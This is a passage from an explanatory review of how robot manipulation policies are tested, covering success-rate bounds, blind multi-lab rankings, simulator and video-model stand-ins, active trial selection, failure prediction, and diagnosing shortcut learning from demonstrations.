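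Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, used a little-known bound from statistics that is slightly tighter and also allows for failures. They tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table during training. With added objects that weren't red, the policy succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, which gave a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. With another red object, it succeeded in only 4 of 50, and the lower bound was 3.5%. A user who required 60% success could accept the policy in the first setting but not in the second.

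You can compute the bound without knowing how the policy works, but the trials must be independent and conditions must not change between them. Vincent and colleagues warn against running trials until enough have succeeded, or letting the light change as the sun sets. The bound applies only to the environment tested. In their simulations, changing an object's colour badly hurt performance on some tasks and barely affected others, for no obvious reason. The choice of test conditions therefore matters as much as the number of trials.

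### Blind comparisons across laboratories

A laboratory can repeat a test hundreds of times and still learn little about how a policy performs elsewhere. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread its testing over seven universities that had the same type of robot arm. Evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks. For each task, a central server sent two policies without identifying them, and the evaluator ran them one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, said which was better and explained why.

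A standard way to turn such judgements into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that A beats B at

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

Atreya and colleagues extended the model to account for differences in task difficulty and in the policies' strengths. They collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. To check the ranking, they also had evaluators run the other five policies in every scene, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The pairwise ranking agreed with this exhaustive ranking better than a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check favours *RoboArena* somewhat, because the exhaustive ranking used the same scenes as the pairs.

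The study reported no confidence intervals, an omission that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises. Snyder and colleagues later applied N-SCORE to the progress scores from four of the policies and could tell all four apart.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, with 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, using four types of robot. With randomly chosen pairs of policies, the ranking took roughly 1,000 comparisons to reach about 90% agreement with the final ranking. Choosing the most informative pairs reduced this to 400 to 500. But a stable ranking may not apply to other robots. In a separate part of the study, where the policies were first trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, their rankings on different robots agreed only weakly (0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1).

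Comparisons like these show which policy does better over a wide mix of places. Because evaluators vary the scene, task and lighting all at once, the results can't isolate how much a change in lighting alone lowers a policy's performance. Measuring that effect requires controlled tests that change one factor at a time, as Atreya and colleagues acknowledge.

### A minimum report

Readers can judge a claim of robustness only if the tester reports at least five things:

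- **Number of trials.** Give the counts for each policy and condition, with intervals, and say whether you fixed the number in advance or used a sequential test.
- **Starting states.** Describe how you chose them and whether every policy and condition used the same ones.
- **Success rule.** Write it before testing, including the time limit. Three of Kress-Gazit's team once watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and one a success.
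- **Who judged.** Say whether the judges knew which policy was running and whether they had also given the demonstrations. The Toyota team had other people recheck about 27% of its real rollouts, and they disagreed about success in 2.3% of those.
- **Number of training seeds.** Say how many times you trained the policy from different random seeds. The person who gave the demonstrations is a further source of variation, which new seeds do not measure.

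One trained policy for the mug robot might succeed in 41 of 50 runs in daylight and 33 of 50 in evening light, starting from the same 50 states. A judge who doesn't know the purpose of the test counts a run as a success if the mug is upside down on the rack, unbroken, within 60 seconds. The success rate drops by 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 32 if we ignore that the runs were paired by starting state. This doesn't quite show that evening light does any harm, but it also can't rule out a loss of almost a third of all runs.

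## Can simulation and automated search find failures that a few robot trials miss?

The mug robot's 100 runs in daylight and evening light tested one feature at two levels. Testing every combination of six features (mug shape, mug position, lighting, camera position, counter height and clutter) at five levels each would require 5⁶, or 15,625, conditions. At a minute per run, trying each condition once would take about 260 hours, and trying each ten times would take about 2,600.

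Changing one feature at a time needs only 25 conditions, but it misses failures that happen only when several features change together. Random testing can miss them too. If the robot always fails in 1% of the conditions and succeeds in the rest, there is about a 60% chance that 50 runs in randomly chosen conditions will all succeed.

Testers can run far more trials in a simulator or a video-generating model than on a robot. They can also run only a few robot trials and use an algorithm to choose them.

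### Matching a simulator to a real robot

Policies tested on LIBERO usually learn from simulated demonstrations, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would work on real robots. To replace robot trials with simulation, a tester takes a policy trained on real data and runs it in a simulated copy of a real test. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) established this approach with SIMPLER (also called SimplerEnv) and compared the simulated results with real trials.

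The company X Square Robot describes a recent version in *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). Its engineers matched the simulator to a two-armed robot as follows:

1. Record the real arms' movements while a person steers them.
2. Send the same commands to the simulated arms and measure how far their positions and angles differ from the recording.
3. Let a search algorithm adjust two control settings, one for how hard the joints pull towards their targets and one for how strongly they damp the motion, until the difference is as small as possible.
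4. Check the chosen settings on recordings that the search did not use.
5. Copy the real scene by hand, including the lights and objects.

After this tuning, the simulated and real arms stayed within millimetres of each other when given the same commands. But the tuning covers only the arms' motion. Contact with a mug also depends on friction, weight and how the surfaces deform, which these recordings do not measure.

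### How testers measure agreement

Testers usually report two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation is 1 when simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The other measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), checks whether the simulator puts policies in the right order:

MMRV = (1/n) × the sum over policies i of [the largest vᵢⱼ over all policies j],

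where n is the number of policies. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, vᵢⱼ is the gap between their real success rates. Otherwise it is zero.

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 40% of real runs, and in 50%, 55% and 20% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks the first two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. The correlation between real and simulated success rates is 0.93. Both figures look good even though the simulated rates are 15 to 30 points too low. A developer could use a simulator like this to help choose a policy, but a household could not rely on it to predict how often the robot will succeed.

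### What X2Real and RoboLab found

X Square Robot tested its simulator on eight tasks, using one policy trained only on real data. Across five ordinary tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96. Adding three tasks that needed precision reduced the correlation to 0.74. Scores for partial progress had a correlation of 0.84 across all eight tasks, the figure the company gives in its summary.

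With only eight tasks, the 95% interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.33 to 0.97. The figure also compares tasks for a single policy, so it is evidence that the simulator can separate easy tasks from hard ones, but not that it can rank policies.

Recordings of the runs explain some of the mismatch. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, but in simulation it typically needed many attempts to pick up the spoon. It put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real runs and none of the simulated ones. Retrying didn't work in this task because a failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses, leaving the policy in a situation it had not trained for.

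A simulator can also make a policy look more useful than it would be on a robot. X Square Robot had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, control simulated arms in unfamiliar conditions. Astra succeeded in 36% of runs, slightly more than the 34% for the best specialised robot policy in the comparison. But it took more than 30 seconds over each decision, and the simulation paused during that time, whereas objects around a real robot could keep moving.

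*RoboLab*, NVIDIA's benchmark of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, provides more direct evidence on ranking policies. Its developers tested policies fine-tuned on real data from one type of robot arm, with 10 runs per task. Four of them also had scores from RoboArena, the blind comparison on real robots at seven universities. The simulator ranked those four in the same order: π0.5 (28% success), π0-FAST (15.5%), π0 (5%) and PaliGemma (3.4%).

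Four policies can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match the real one about 4% of the time. The agreement is encouraging, but it is between overall scores on two different sets of tasks. The developers leave comparisons of individual tasks and movements to later work.

### Varying many things at once

A simulator makes it practical to vary several features together and work out afterwards which ones mattered. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* recommends this because testing every variable separately soon becomes unmanageable. The tester draws random settings, runs the policy, and then estimates how the settings are distributed among the successful runs. By Bayes' rule,

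p(settings | success) ∝ p(success | settings) × p(settings).

Suppose the tester moves the wrist camera a random distance of up to 10 cm in each run, and the camera is within 5 cm of its usual place in half the runs. If those runs account for 80% of the successes, the policy is four times as likely to succeed with the camera within 5 cm as with it further away. RoboLab trains a neural network to make this kind of estimate for many settings at once.

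On two simple tasks, putting a banana, or a banana and a cube, into a bowl, three of the policies had these success rates:

| What changes | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposed light | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Background | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Objects moved within a 10 cm range | 95% | 55% | 22.5% |
| Objects moved within a 30 cm range | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
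| External camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

All three policies did worse when the wrist camera was moved than when the external camera was moved. A tester could easily overlook this on a real robot, because the wrist camera normally stays bolted in place. Lighting also affected π0, whose success rate fell from 70% in dim light to zero in overexposed light. The developers describe the models as robust to lighting, with success rates of 90% to 100%, which is true of π0.5 but not of π0.

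RoboLab covers only rigid objects on tables. Cloth, cables and tasks that need careful force control are harder to simulate, and a household robot will encounter many of them.

### Generating the test as video

Building a simulated kitchen requires obtaining a 3D model of every object and setting its physical properties. A video model avoids this work by learning from recordings what usually happens next. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used such a model to test policies for a two-armed robot.

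Further training on robot recordings turned Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, into one that predicts what a robot's four cameras will record, given their current images and a sequence of planned arm positions. The policy receives a starting image and chooses the robot's next movements, the video model generates the resulting images, and the policy responds to them. This continues for eight seconds, then a person watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

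The team compared the video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. Across 80 familiar combinations of scene and instruction, the model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

They then tested unfamiliar scenes. An image editor altered a photograph from the overhead camera, and another version of Veo filled in the views from the other cameras. In one example, the editor added a pink brush to a scene with a banana, and the robot had to pick up the brush instead of the banana. The team built each edited scene in the real world to check the predictions. For the best policy, the video model predicted that extra soft toys on the table would harm performance least, a coloured cloth more, and a new object to pick up most. Real trials broadly confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06.

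Those figures compare only four kinds of change. With four points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time. Strong correlations across five versions of the policy gave further support for the cloth and the soft toys. The comparison was less informative for new objects because every version did badly with them.

The videos also helped explain failures. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for the familiar banana instead. In scenes designed to be dangerous, the model predicted that the robot would touch a person's hand while grabbing a block, and would close a laptop that had scissors lying on it. Looking for the first of these two failures with a real hand would have been hard to justify. Choromanski and colleagues reproduced both on the real robot using props.

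The video model is particularly weak at simulating contact with small objects, where a few millimetres can decide whether a grasp succeeds. It also sometimes generates spurious objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Such an object can create a failure or hide one, so a tester should reproduce important results on the robot. The eight-second limit also rules out most household jobs, such as loading a dishwasher.

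### Choosing the next robot trial

Other methods run every trial on the real robot but choose the trials more carefully. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) chooses which policy to test next and on which task. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to find the conditions in which a single policy works.

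They fine-tuned π0 to pick up a block, set a cup upright and put a block in a lidded pot. For each task, they varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid and used three table heights and three camera positions. They excluded arrangements that the arm could not reach or that made objects overlap, then ran each of the remaining 2,331 combinations once, at about a minute per run. This gave them a complete set of results to compare shorter tests against.

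Their method builds an estimate of that map from 100 trials:

1. Run the policy in 30 randomly chosen conditions and score its progress.
2. Fit a probabilistic model that predicts the score in every condition and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Calculate which untested condition would be most informative.
4. Run the robot there, add the result to the data, and return to step 2.

One of the models they tried, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions give similar results. It sets the similarity of two conditions, x and x′, to

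k(x, x′) = σ² exp[−Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²/ℓᵢ²],

where i runs over the features, σ² is the overall variance of the scores and ℓᵢ is a length scale that the model learns for each feature. If two conditions differ in one feature by exactly its length scale, the predicted correlation between their results is 0.37. At twice that distance it is 0.02. A long length scale for table height would mean that the height hardly matters, so the robot needs few trials at other heights.

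The best combination in the comparison used several neural networks trained from different random starts. It chose conditions where each network made a confident prediction but the predictions differed. This disagreement suggests that another trial would help. If every network predicts that the result could go either way, the outcome may be noisy, and one more trial would add little.

Active testing typically matched the best accuracy that random testing reached in 100 trials, using 20 to 40 fewer trials. That is a useful reduction, but random testing was already a strong baseline. Liao and colleagues ran both methods on recorded results, so they did not measure the time needed to rearrange the scene in the order the algorithm chose. An algorithm might change the table height at almost every trial, while a tester who works through the conditions in order can leave it fixed for hundreds of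 runs.

The maps showed that object position affected the policy most, followed by the camera and then table height. The researchers point out that this ranking depends on the size of the changes. The new object positions were about 6 inches from the trained ones and the new camera position about 2.5 feet, but the table height changed by only an inch. When several features changed together, the combined loss was roughly the sum of the separate losses. A model can learn that pattern from few trials, but a failure confined to one rare combination would be much harder to predict.

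### Predicting failures from edited photographs

A tester can also estimate which changes will cause trouble before running any trials in the changed conditions. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, developed a method called RoboART for this purpose. ("Red teaming" means looking for weaknesses by playing the part of an opponent.)

RoboART starts with photographs from the start of ordinary runs. An image generator edits them according to a written instruction, such as adding a person near the table, and a second model discards edits that don't match the instruction. RoboART then compares the policy's embedding of each edited image (the list of numbers that represents it) with the policy's embeddings of training images, and flags the edited image if even the closest training embeddings are too different.

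The tester sets the threshold using the policy's ordinary success rate. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold is the distance that flags 35% of ordinary images. The predicted success rate after a change is then

1 − (the fraction of edited images flagged).

So if editing the table height caused RoboART to flag 90 of 100 images, it would predict 10% success.

Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies for grasping objects, trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations from motion-planning software rather than people. They compared RoboART's predictions for 12 changes with the results of more than 500 real trials. The rank correlations were 0.8 and 0.7, and the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 real trials per change, chance alone could produce an average error of up to about 9 points,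 which could explain most of the 10-point error but not the 19-point error.

Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the first policy's success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference, a contrast that would have been hard to guess. The researchers collected about an hour of new training data in each of the three conditions that RoboART predicted would be worst. Success in those conditions rose to between two and seven times its previous level.

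RoboART can't detect changes that leave the image the same, such as a mug that is heavier than it looks. It also evaluates only the first moment of a run, and the mug robot could start from a familiar scene and still drop the mug on the way to the rack.

### When the stand-in is wrong

With all these methods, developers check a simulator or a prediction on policies and scenes that they can also test on a robot, then rely on it for those they can't test, where they need it most and it may be least accurate. X2Real's results give some reason to worry, because agreement fell as soon as the tasks needed precision. Active evaluation avoids part of this problem by running real trials, but it still relies on a model to predict results for the conditions it skips.

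Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, offer a partial answer called SureSim. The tester simulates many conditions, picks some of them at random, and runs the robot in those as well. The paired runs show how wrong the simulator is on average, and the tester corrects for that error:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

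Suppose the mug robot averages 0.50 across 760 simulated scenes. The tester also runs 60 of those scenes on the real robot, which averages 0.70 on them, compared with 0.55 in simulation. Adding the 0.15 difference as a correction gives an estimate of 0.65. If the simulator always scores the robot too low, this correction removes the bias.

The extra simulations narrow the confidence interval only if the differences between paired real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have the same variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

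The experiments fit this rule. Badithela and colleagues took a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with about 120 other objects, mostly toy food and kitchen items. The correlation between real and simulated scores for the same object was 0.72. SureSim used 60 objects tested both on the robot and in simulation, plus 700 tested only in simulation. Matching its interval without simulation would have taken over 25% more robot trials. For a fine-tuned π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the corresponding figure was a little over 20%.

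Without the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit. The simulator's results reflected the difficulty of that position but could not predict the smaller differences between the others. A simulator can therefore show a high correlation across a wide mix of conditions and still be useless within a narrower range.

SureSim's guarantee also requires the paired and simulated conditions to come from the same range. In these experiments, the extra simulated objects came from a different collection, filtered to resemble the real ones, so the requirement held only approximately. The correction applies to the average, and sixty randomly chosen robot trials will probably include too few examples of a rare failure to establish whether the simulator predicts it correctly.

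### Why a list of failures is not a success rate

Suppose the mug robot always succeeds in 95% of conditions and always fails in the other 5%. A search that is good at finding failures might run 60 of its 100 trials in the failing conditions and record 40 successes. Reporting a 40% success rate would badly understate the robot's reliability, and a better search would produce an even lower figure for the same policy.

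Comparing policies on those failures is also unfair. If a tester searches for conditions where policy A fails and then runs policy B in them, B will tend to look better even if the two are equally reliable, because the tester did not search for B's weaknesses.

A success rate for everyday use has to weight each condition by how often it occurs:

success rate = Σ w(x) × f(x),

where w(x) is the share of the household's runs that take place in condition x, and f(x) is the policy's success probability there. Giving all 15,625 conditions equal weight would also be wrong, since most kitchens are rarely dark and cluttered at the same time. The tester can estimate the rate from separate trials drawn at random from everyday conditions, or use a fitted model like that of Liao and colleagues to predict f(x) across the whole range. The second option needs fewer trials but depends on the model's predictions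 in conditions where the robot has never run.

Failures still matter even when they barely change the success rate. Suppose the robot drops mugs only when the light is dim and the mug is at the far edge of the counter, and this happens in one run in 200. Fixing the problem raises the success rate by only half a percentage point. But if the robot touches someone's hand, also in one run in 200, the household would want to know before switching it on.

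## Does the policy follow the task or an accident of its demonstrations?

A list of the conditions in which a robot fails does not explain why it fails. Suppose the mug robot's trainer always left the mug just to the left of the kettle. The robot could learn to find the mug, or to find the kettle and reach just to the left of it, and either rule would work in every demonstration. *CIVIL* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a robot learns to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may infer the cup's position from the bowl's, and its trainer will not find out until someone moves the bowl.

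### What makes a shortcut possible

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, divide everything that varies in the robot's observations into two groups. The task-relevant factors, u, determine the right action, as the instruction and the position of the target do. The irrelevant factors, v, include the background and the camera angle. A policy has learned a shortcut if its actions depend on v as well as u. It has the opportunity to learn one when the training data satisfy

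p(u, v) ≠ p(u) × p(v),

which means that knowing v helps to predict u. A policy trained on such data may still learn the right rule, but good performance on similar data won't show whether it has.

The researchers deliberately trained a shortcut into π0 on a real robot arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations from a left-hand camera, all with the instruction to put a tissue bag on a plate, and 20 from a right-hand camera, all with the instruction to put a snack bag there. Both bags were on the table every time. They fine-tuned π0 on these data, then gave it the snack-bag instruction with the left-hand camera. The robot moved the tissue bag because the camera angle determined which bag it picked up.

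Large public datasets contain many accidental cues that a policy can learn to follow. Open X-Embodiment combines over a million robot runs that different laboratories collected separately. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks appear in more than one laboratory's data, so the background of an image is a strong clue to the task. Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in the SIMPLER simulator. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

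### Measuring how strongly one factor predicts another

Mutual information, I(u, v), measures in bits how much knowing one factor reduces the uncertainty about another. The uncertainty itself is the entropy, H, which is log₂ n bits for a factor with n equally likely values. Xing and colleagues combine the two in a normalised measure,

2 × I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)],

which is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

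Imagine two equally large sets of demonstrations that have no tasks and no camera angles in common. Within each set, task and angle are independent. Knowing the angle then tells you which set a run came from and nothing more, which is exactly 1 bit, so I(u, v) = 1. The entropy of the task over all the data is the average of its entropies in the two sets, plus 1 bit for which set it is, and the same goes for the angle. Substituting these values gives

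4 / (C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

In the two-bag experiment, each set had one task and one angle, so all four entropies are zero, C = 0, and the measure is 1. If each set had four equally likely tasks and four equally likely angles, every entropy would be 2 bits, C would be 8, and the measure would fall to 4/12, or 1/3.

Variety within each set weakens the correlation but does not remove it, because it increases the total entropy in the denominator while I(u, v) stays at 1 bit. With four tasks in each set, knowing the camera angle still narrows eight possible tasks to four. The two sets need to share tasks or angles to remove that bit.

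Sharing tasks and camera angles across datasets is not always enough either. Xing and colleagues state an upper bound for overlapping sets that reaches zero when both sets contain all the same tasks and angles. This bound is wrong in general because it leaves out how often each task and angle occurs. Suppose one laboratory uses a mug in 90% of its runs and the left-hand camera in 90%, another uses each in 10%, and both choose the object and camera independently. Both laboratories have every combination, so the bound is zero. But in the pooled data the mug appears in 82% of left-camera runs and 18% of right-camera runs, and the normalised measure is 0.32.

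### Testing the pairs that training left out

A crossed test breaks the correlation on purpose. Call the two cameras A and B and the two instructions C and D. The trainer demonstrates two of the four pairs, and the tester runs the other two:

| | Instruction C (tissue bag) | Instruction D (snack bag) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera A (left) | Trained | Tested |
| Camera B (right) | Tested | Trained |

The robot's choice depends on the instruction if it picks up the bag the instruction names, and on the camera if it picks up the bag that went with that camera in training. The tester needs to try both missing pairs, because a robot that always took the tissue bag would seem to follow the instruction in (B, C) and the camera in (A, D). The tester should also rerun the trained pairs to check that the policy can do both tasks.

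Success rates are a poor way to score this test because the policy has never practised instruction D from camera A, so it might choose the right bag but fail to grasp it. Xing and colleagues instead had people watch the videos and score each run 1 if the robot attempted the task that went with the camera, 0 if it attempted the instruction, and 0.5 if they couldn't tell. The fine-tuned π0 averaged 0.6 and succeeded in 20% of runs, so the camera strongly influenced which task it attempted but didn't always determine it.

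The researchers then repeated the design in simulation, using ten LIBERO tasks that differ in where a bowl stands before the robot puts it on a red plate. Each of two training sets had its own one to five bowl positions and its own range of camera angles, with 200 demonstrations per task. The researchers trained Diffusion Policy, MiniVLA and π0, and tested each with the bowl positions of one set and the camera angles of the other.

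All three policies failed every crossed run when the angles within each set were too alike or the two sets' angles were too far apart. They succeeded in some runs when the range within each set was widened or the two ranges were moved closer together. More bowl positions per set also helped the two VLAs, but did not weaken the shortcut in Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction. As the data became more varied, the policies first stopped going to the wrong place and only later began to succeed, so success rates alone would have missed the earlier change. The researchers chose the camera angles to capture the point where each policy stopped using the shortcut and began following the task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the structure of the data causes shortcuts, but it can't show how common they are in ordinary training.

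Crossing factors can also separate two shortcuts that produce the same behaviour. When objects trade places in LIBERO-PRO, most policies reach for the spot where the requested object used to be. Either the familiar scene or the object's name could trigger that movement. To find out which, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the place where the scene's original target belonged, so the scene was triggering their movement. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to the place where the newly named object had stood in its own demonstrations, even though it now stood somewhere else, so they were using the instruction to recall a location.

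### Changing one input at a time

A tester who can't control the training data can still change a single input to a finished policy. Zhou and colleagues made three such changes to a LIBERO task in which the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. They describe the results but give no counts.

When they removed the bottle, the arm still went to its usual place and closed on nothing. The policy can evidently begin a grasp without seeing its target. But it has to output some movement, and no demonstration covered a missing bottle. A policy that normally uses the bottle's position could still default to the usual place when the bottle is missing. The same doubt applies to a result in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025), which reports that a diffusion policy shown pictures of cats and dogs still produced a movement from its training data.

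When a tin of soup was put where the bottle had been, the robot picked up the soup. It did not check what it was grasping, but this test does not show whether it was reaching for that place or for the nearest graspable object. Repeating the test with the bottle elsewhere on the table would help show which, because the robot would then have a correct option.

With "xxx" as the instruction, the robot made almost the same movement as before. This shows that the scene alone was enough to produce the movement, but not that the policy would ignore a meaningful instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured how often three policies succeed with no instruction at all. In one LIBERO group, Goal, all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the scene can't reveal which task to do:

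| Policy | With instructions, all groups | Without, all groups | Without, Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

A policy that always did the same one of the ten Goal tasks would succeed in 10% of runs. With instructions, all three policies succeed in over 95% of Goal runs, so they do use language when the scene doesn't determine the task.

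π0's large drop is hard to interpret. It may rely more on instructions than the others do, or an empty instruction may be so unlike its training data that it disrupts the policy. *LangForce* (2026) avoids this problem by training a policy without instructions from the start. That policy succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with instructions. The small gap means that the benchmark hardly tests language, though it can't tell us how the policy trained with instructions makes its choices.

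A sensible new instruction is a better test than a nonsense one because it gives the robot a correct task to perform. In Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF benchmark, the robot is told to do a different feasible task in a familiar scene. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of runs and the scene's old task in 60.9%. When the researchers removed the old task's object from one group of scenes, average success on the new tasks across the three policies rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had apparently been drawing the arm away from tasks the robot could do. Removing an object also simplifies the scene, so the test needs a control in which the object removed belongs to neither task.

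Singh and Kanjilal altered the list of objects and positions that RageVLA receives, giving each object the position of the next one, but left the camera images correct. In 200 runs with LIBERO's original layouts, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. When objects had swapped places, it fell from 96.5% to 3%.

They conclude that the policy acts on the positions it receives. The list of positions certainly matters, but training never included a list that contradicted the images, so the contradiction may have caused some of the failures. Recording where the gripper closed would separate the two explanations. If it closed at the false positions, the policy was following the list, and if it wandered, the contradiction had disrupted the policy.

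Deleting the list is a fairer change, because RageVLA was sometimes trained without it. Without the list, success stayed at 96.5% in the original layouts but fell to 69% in the swapped ones. The policy can therefore often find the target from its other inputs, and needs the list mainly when objects have moved.

### Finding the object and reaching for its old place

These tests look only at the policy's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues examined the internals of π0.5 to find out why it so often misses an object that has moved. An instruction can affect its actions by two routes. On the image route, the parts of the network that process the picture use the instruction to pick out the named object, and the parts that plan the movement then use the processed picture. On the direct route, the planning parts use the instruction itself.

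In 200 runs with moved objects, π0.5 reached the right object 29 times. Blocking the direct route raised this to 64, while blocking the image route reduced it to zero. Blocking the direct route had little effect in the original scenes, where the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs. It seems that π0.5 often locates the moved object, but the direct route pulls the arm back to the object's old position.

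The rise to 64 is stronger evidence than the fall from 29 to zero. Blocking part of a network is another unnatural change, so the fall could simply be damage, but damage rarely makes a policy better. The researchers then strengthened the image route and weakened the direct one without retraining. Success on moved objects in LIBERO-PRO's Object group rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on standard LIBERO fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. At least some of the original failures were therefore not due to a lack of skill.

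The cause of failure also differed between objects, although the failures look the same to an observer. The adjustment helped with soup and butter but not with barbecue sauce, which the network had not picked out by name.

### When more information makes a policy worse

Some shortcuts come from the effects of the demonstrator's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical policy that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so it predicts braking almost perfectly. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on will not brake for a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard makes the policy safer, even though it removes information.

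They reproduced the effect in five simple tasks, including a hopping robot and the video game Pong, by giving some policies the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. Policies with and without this input had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those with it needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered the held-out error but also the score. The paper reprints a similar result from another group's driving simulator. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but drove just over half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

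A tester can use the same comparison to diagnose a suspect input, by training one policy with it and one without it and comparing their rollouts. de Haan and colleagues automated the search for the right inputs. They trained a network that could work with any of its inputs switched off, ran it with different combinations, and kept the combination that got the highest reward. This found the right inputs within tens of runs for the hopping robot and for a car climbing a hill. The method works only if the inputs come as separate features, which a camera image of a kitchen does not have.

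The problem is still open. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) list several related failures. In one, which resembles Cowling's motionless arm, driving policies learn that a stopped car stays stopped. The group notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one failure works on another. It adds that some researchers blame the feedback between a policy's actions and its later observations rather than causal confusion.

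They also describe a case that arises when people correct a robot. To avoid retraining a large policy, engineers can train a small module that adds an adjustment to each of its actions. When a person takes over, the module's target is

adjustment = person's action − policy's action.

If the module receives the policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and it must then learn the person's whole action. Suppose the policy would move the gripper 5 mm right and the person moves it 2 mm left. The module can cancel the 5 mm, but it must then predict the 2 mm from the camera images, as if the large policy did not exist. Guo and colleagues prove that, if the module can represent any function of its inputs, this learning problem has the same solutions as ordinary behaviour cloning, however much data there are.

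The module can still succeed under the theorem, since cloning the person would work with enough data. But a small module trained on a few corrections has to relearn skills the large policy already has. Their remedy is to leave the policy's action out of the module's input. With that design, two hours of human data raised π0.5's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%.

### Tracing a failure to particular demonstrations

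Once a test has revealed a shortcut, the trainer will want to know which demonstrations caused it. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026) explains why they are hard to identify. Training compresses all the demonstrations into the network's weights, and deleting a bad one afterwards changes nothing until someone updates the policy. Retraining without each demonstration in turn would show which ones were responsible, but it would take far too much computation.

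Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the answer with influence functions, a way of calculating how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the policy, 25 times for a real robot, and mark each rollout as a success (R = 1) or a failure (R = −1).
2. For each action in a rollout, estimate how much extra weight on each step of each demonstration would raise the probability of that action.
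3. Give each demonstration a score, equal to the average over rollouts of (R/H) × the sum of those effects, where H is the number of steps in a run.
4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrain.

A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a low score, even if the demonstration itself was successful.

The researchers tested the method on a robot that takes a book from a shelf. The robot should pull the book out horizontally, or vertically if another book is stacked on top. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but the horizontal pull usually came with a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when a book was stacked on top, which made the stacked book fall. It succeeded in only 44% of 25 runs. The method gave low scores to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls with a white background.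 After the researchers used the scores to remove half of the demonstrations, success rose to 84% (p ≈ 0.007). Another method, which compared successful and failed runs, wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause of the failures.

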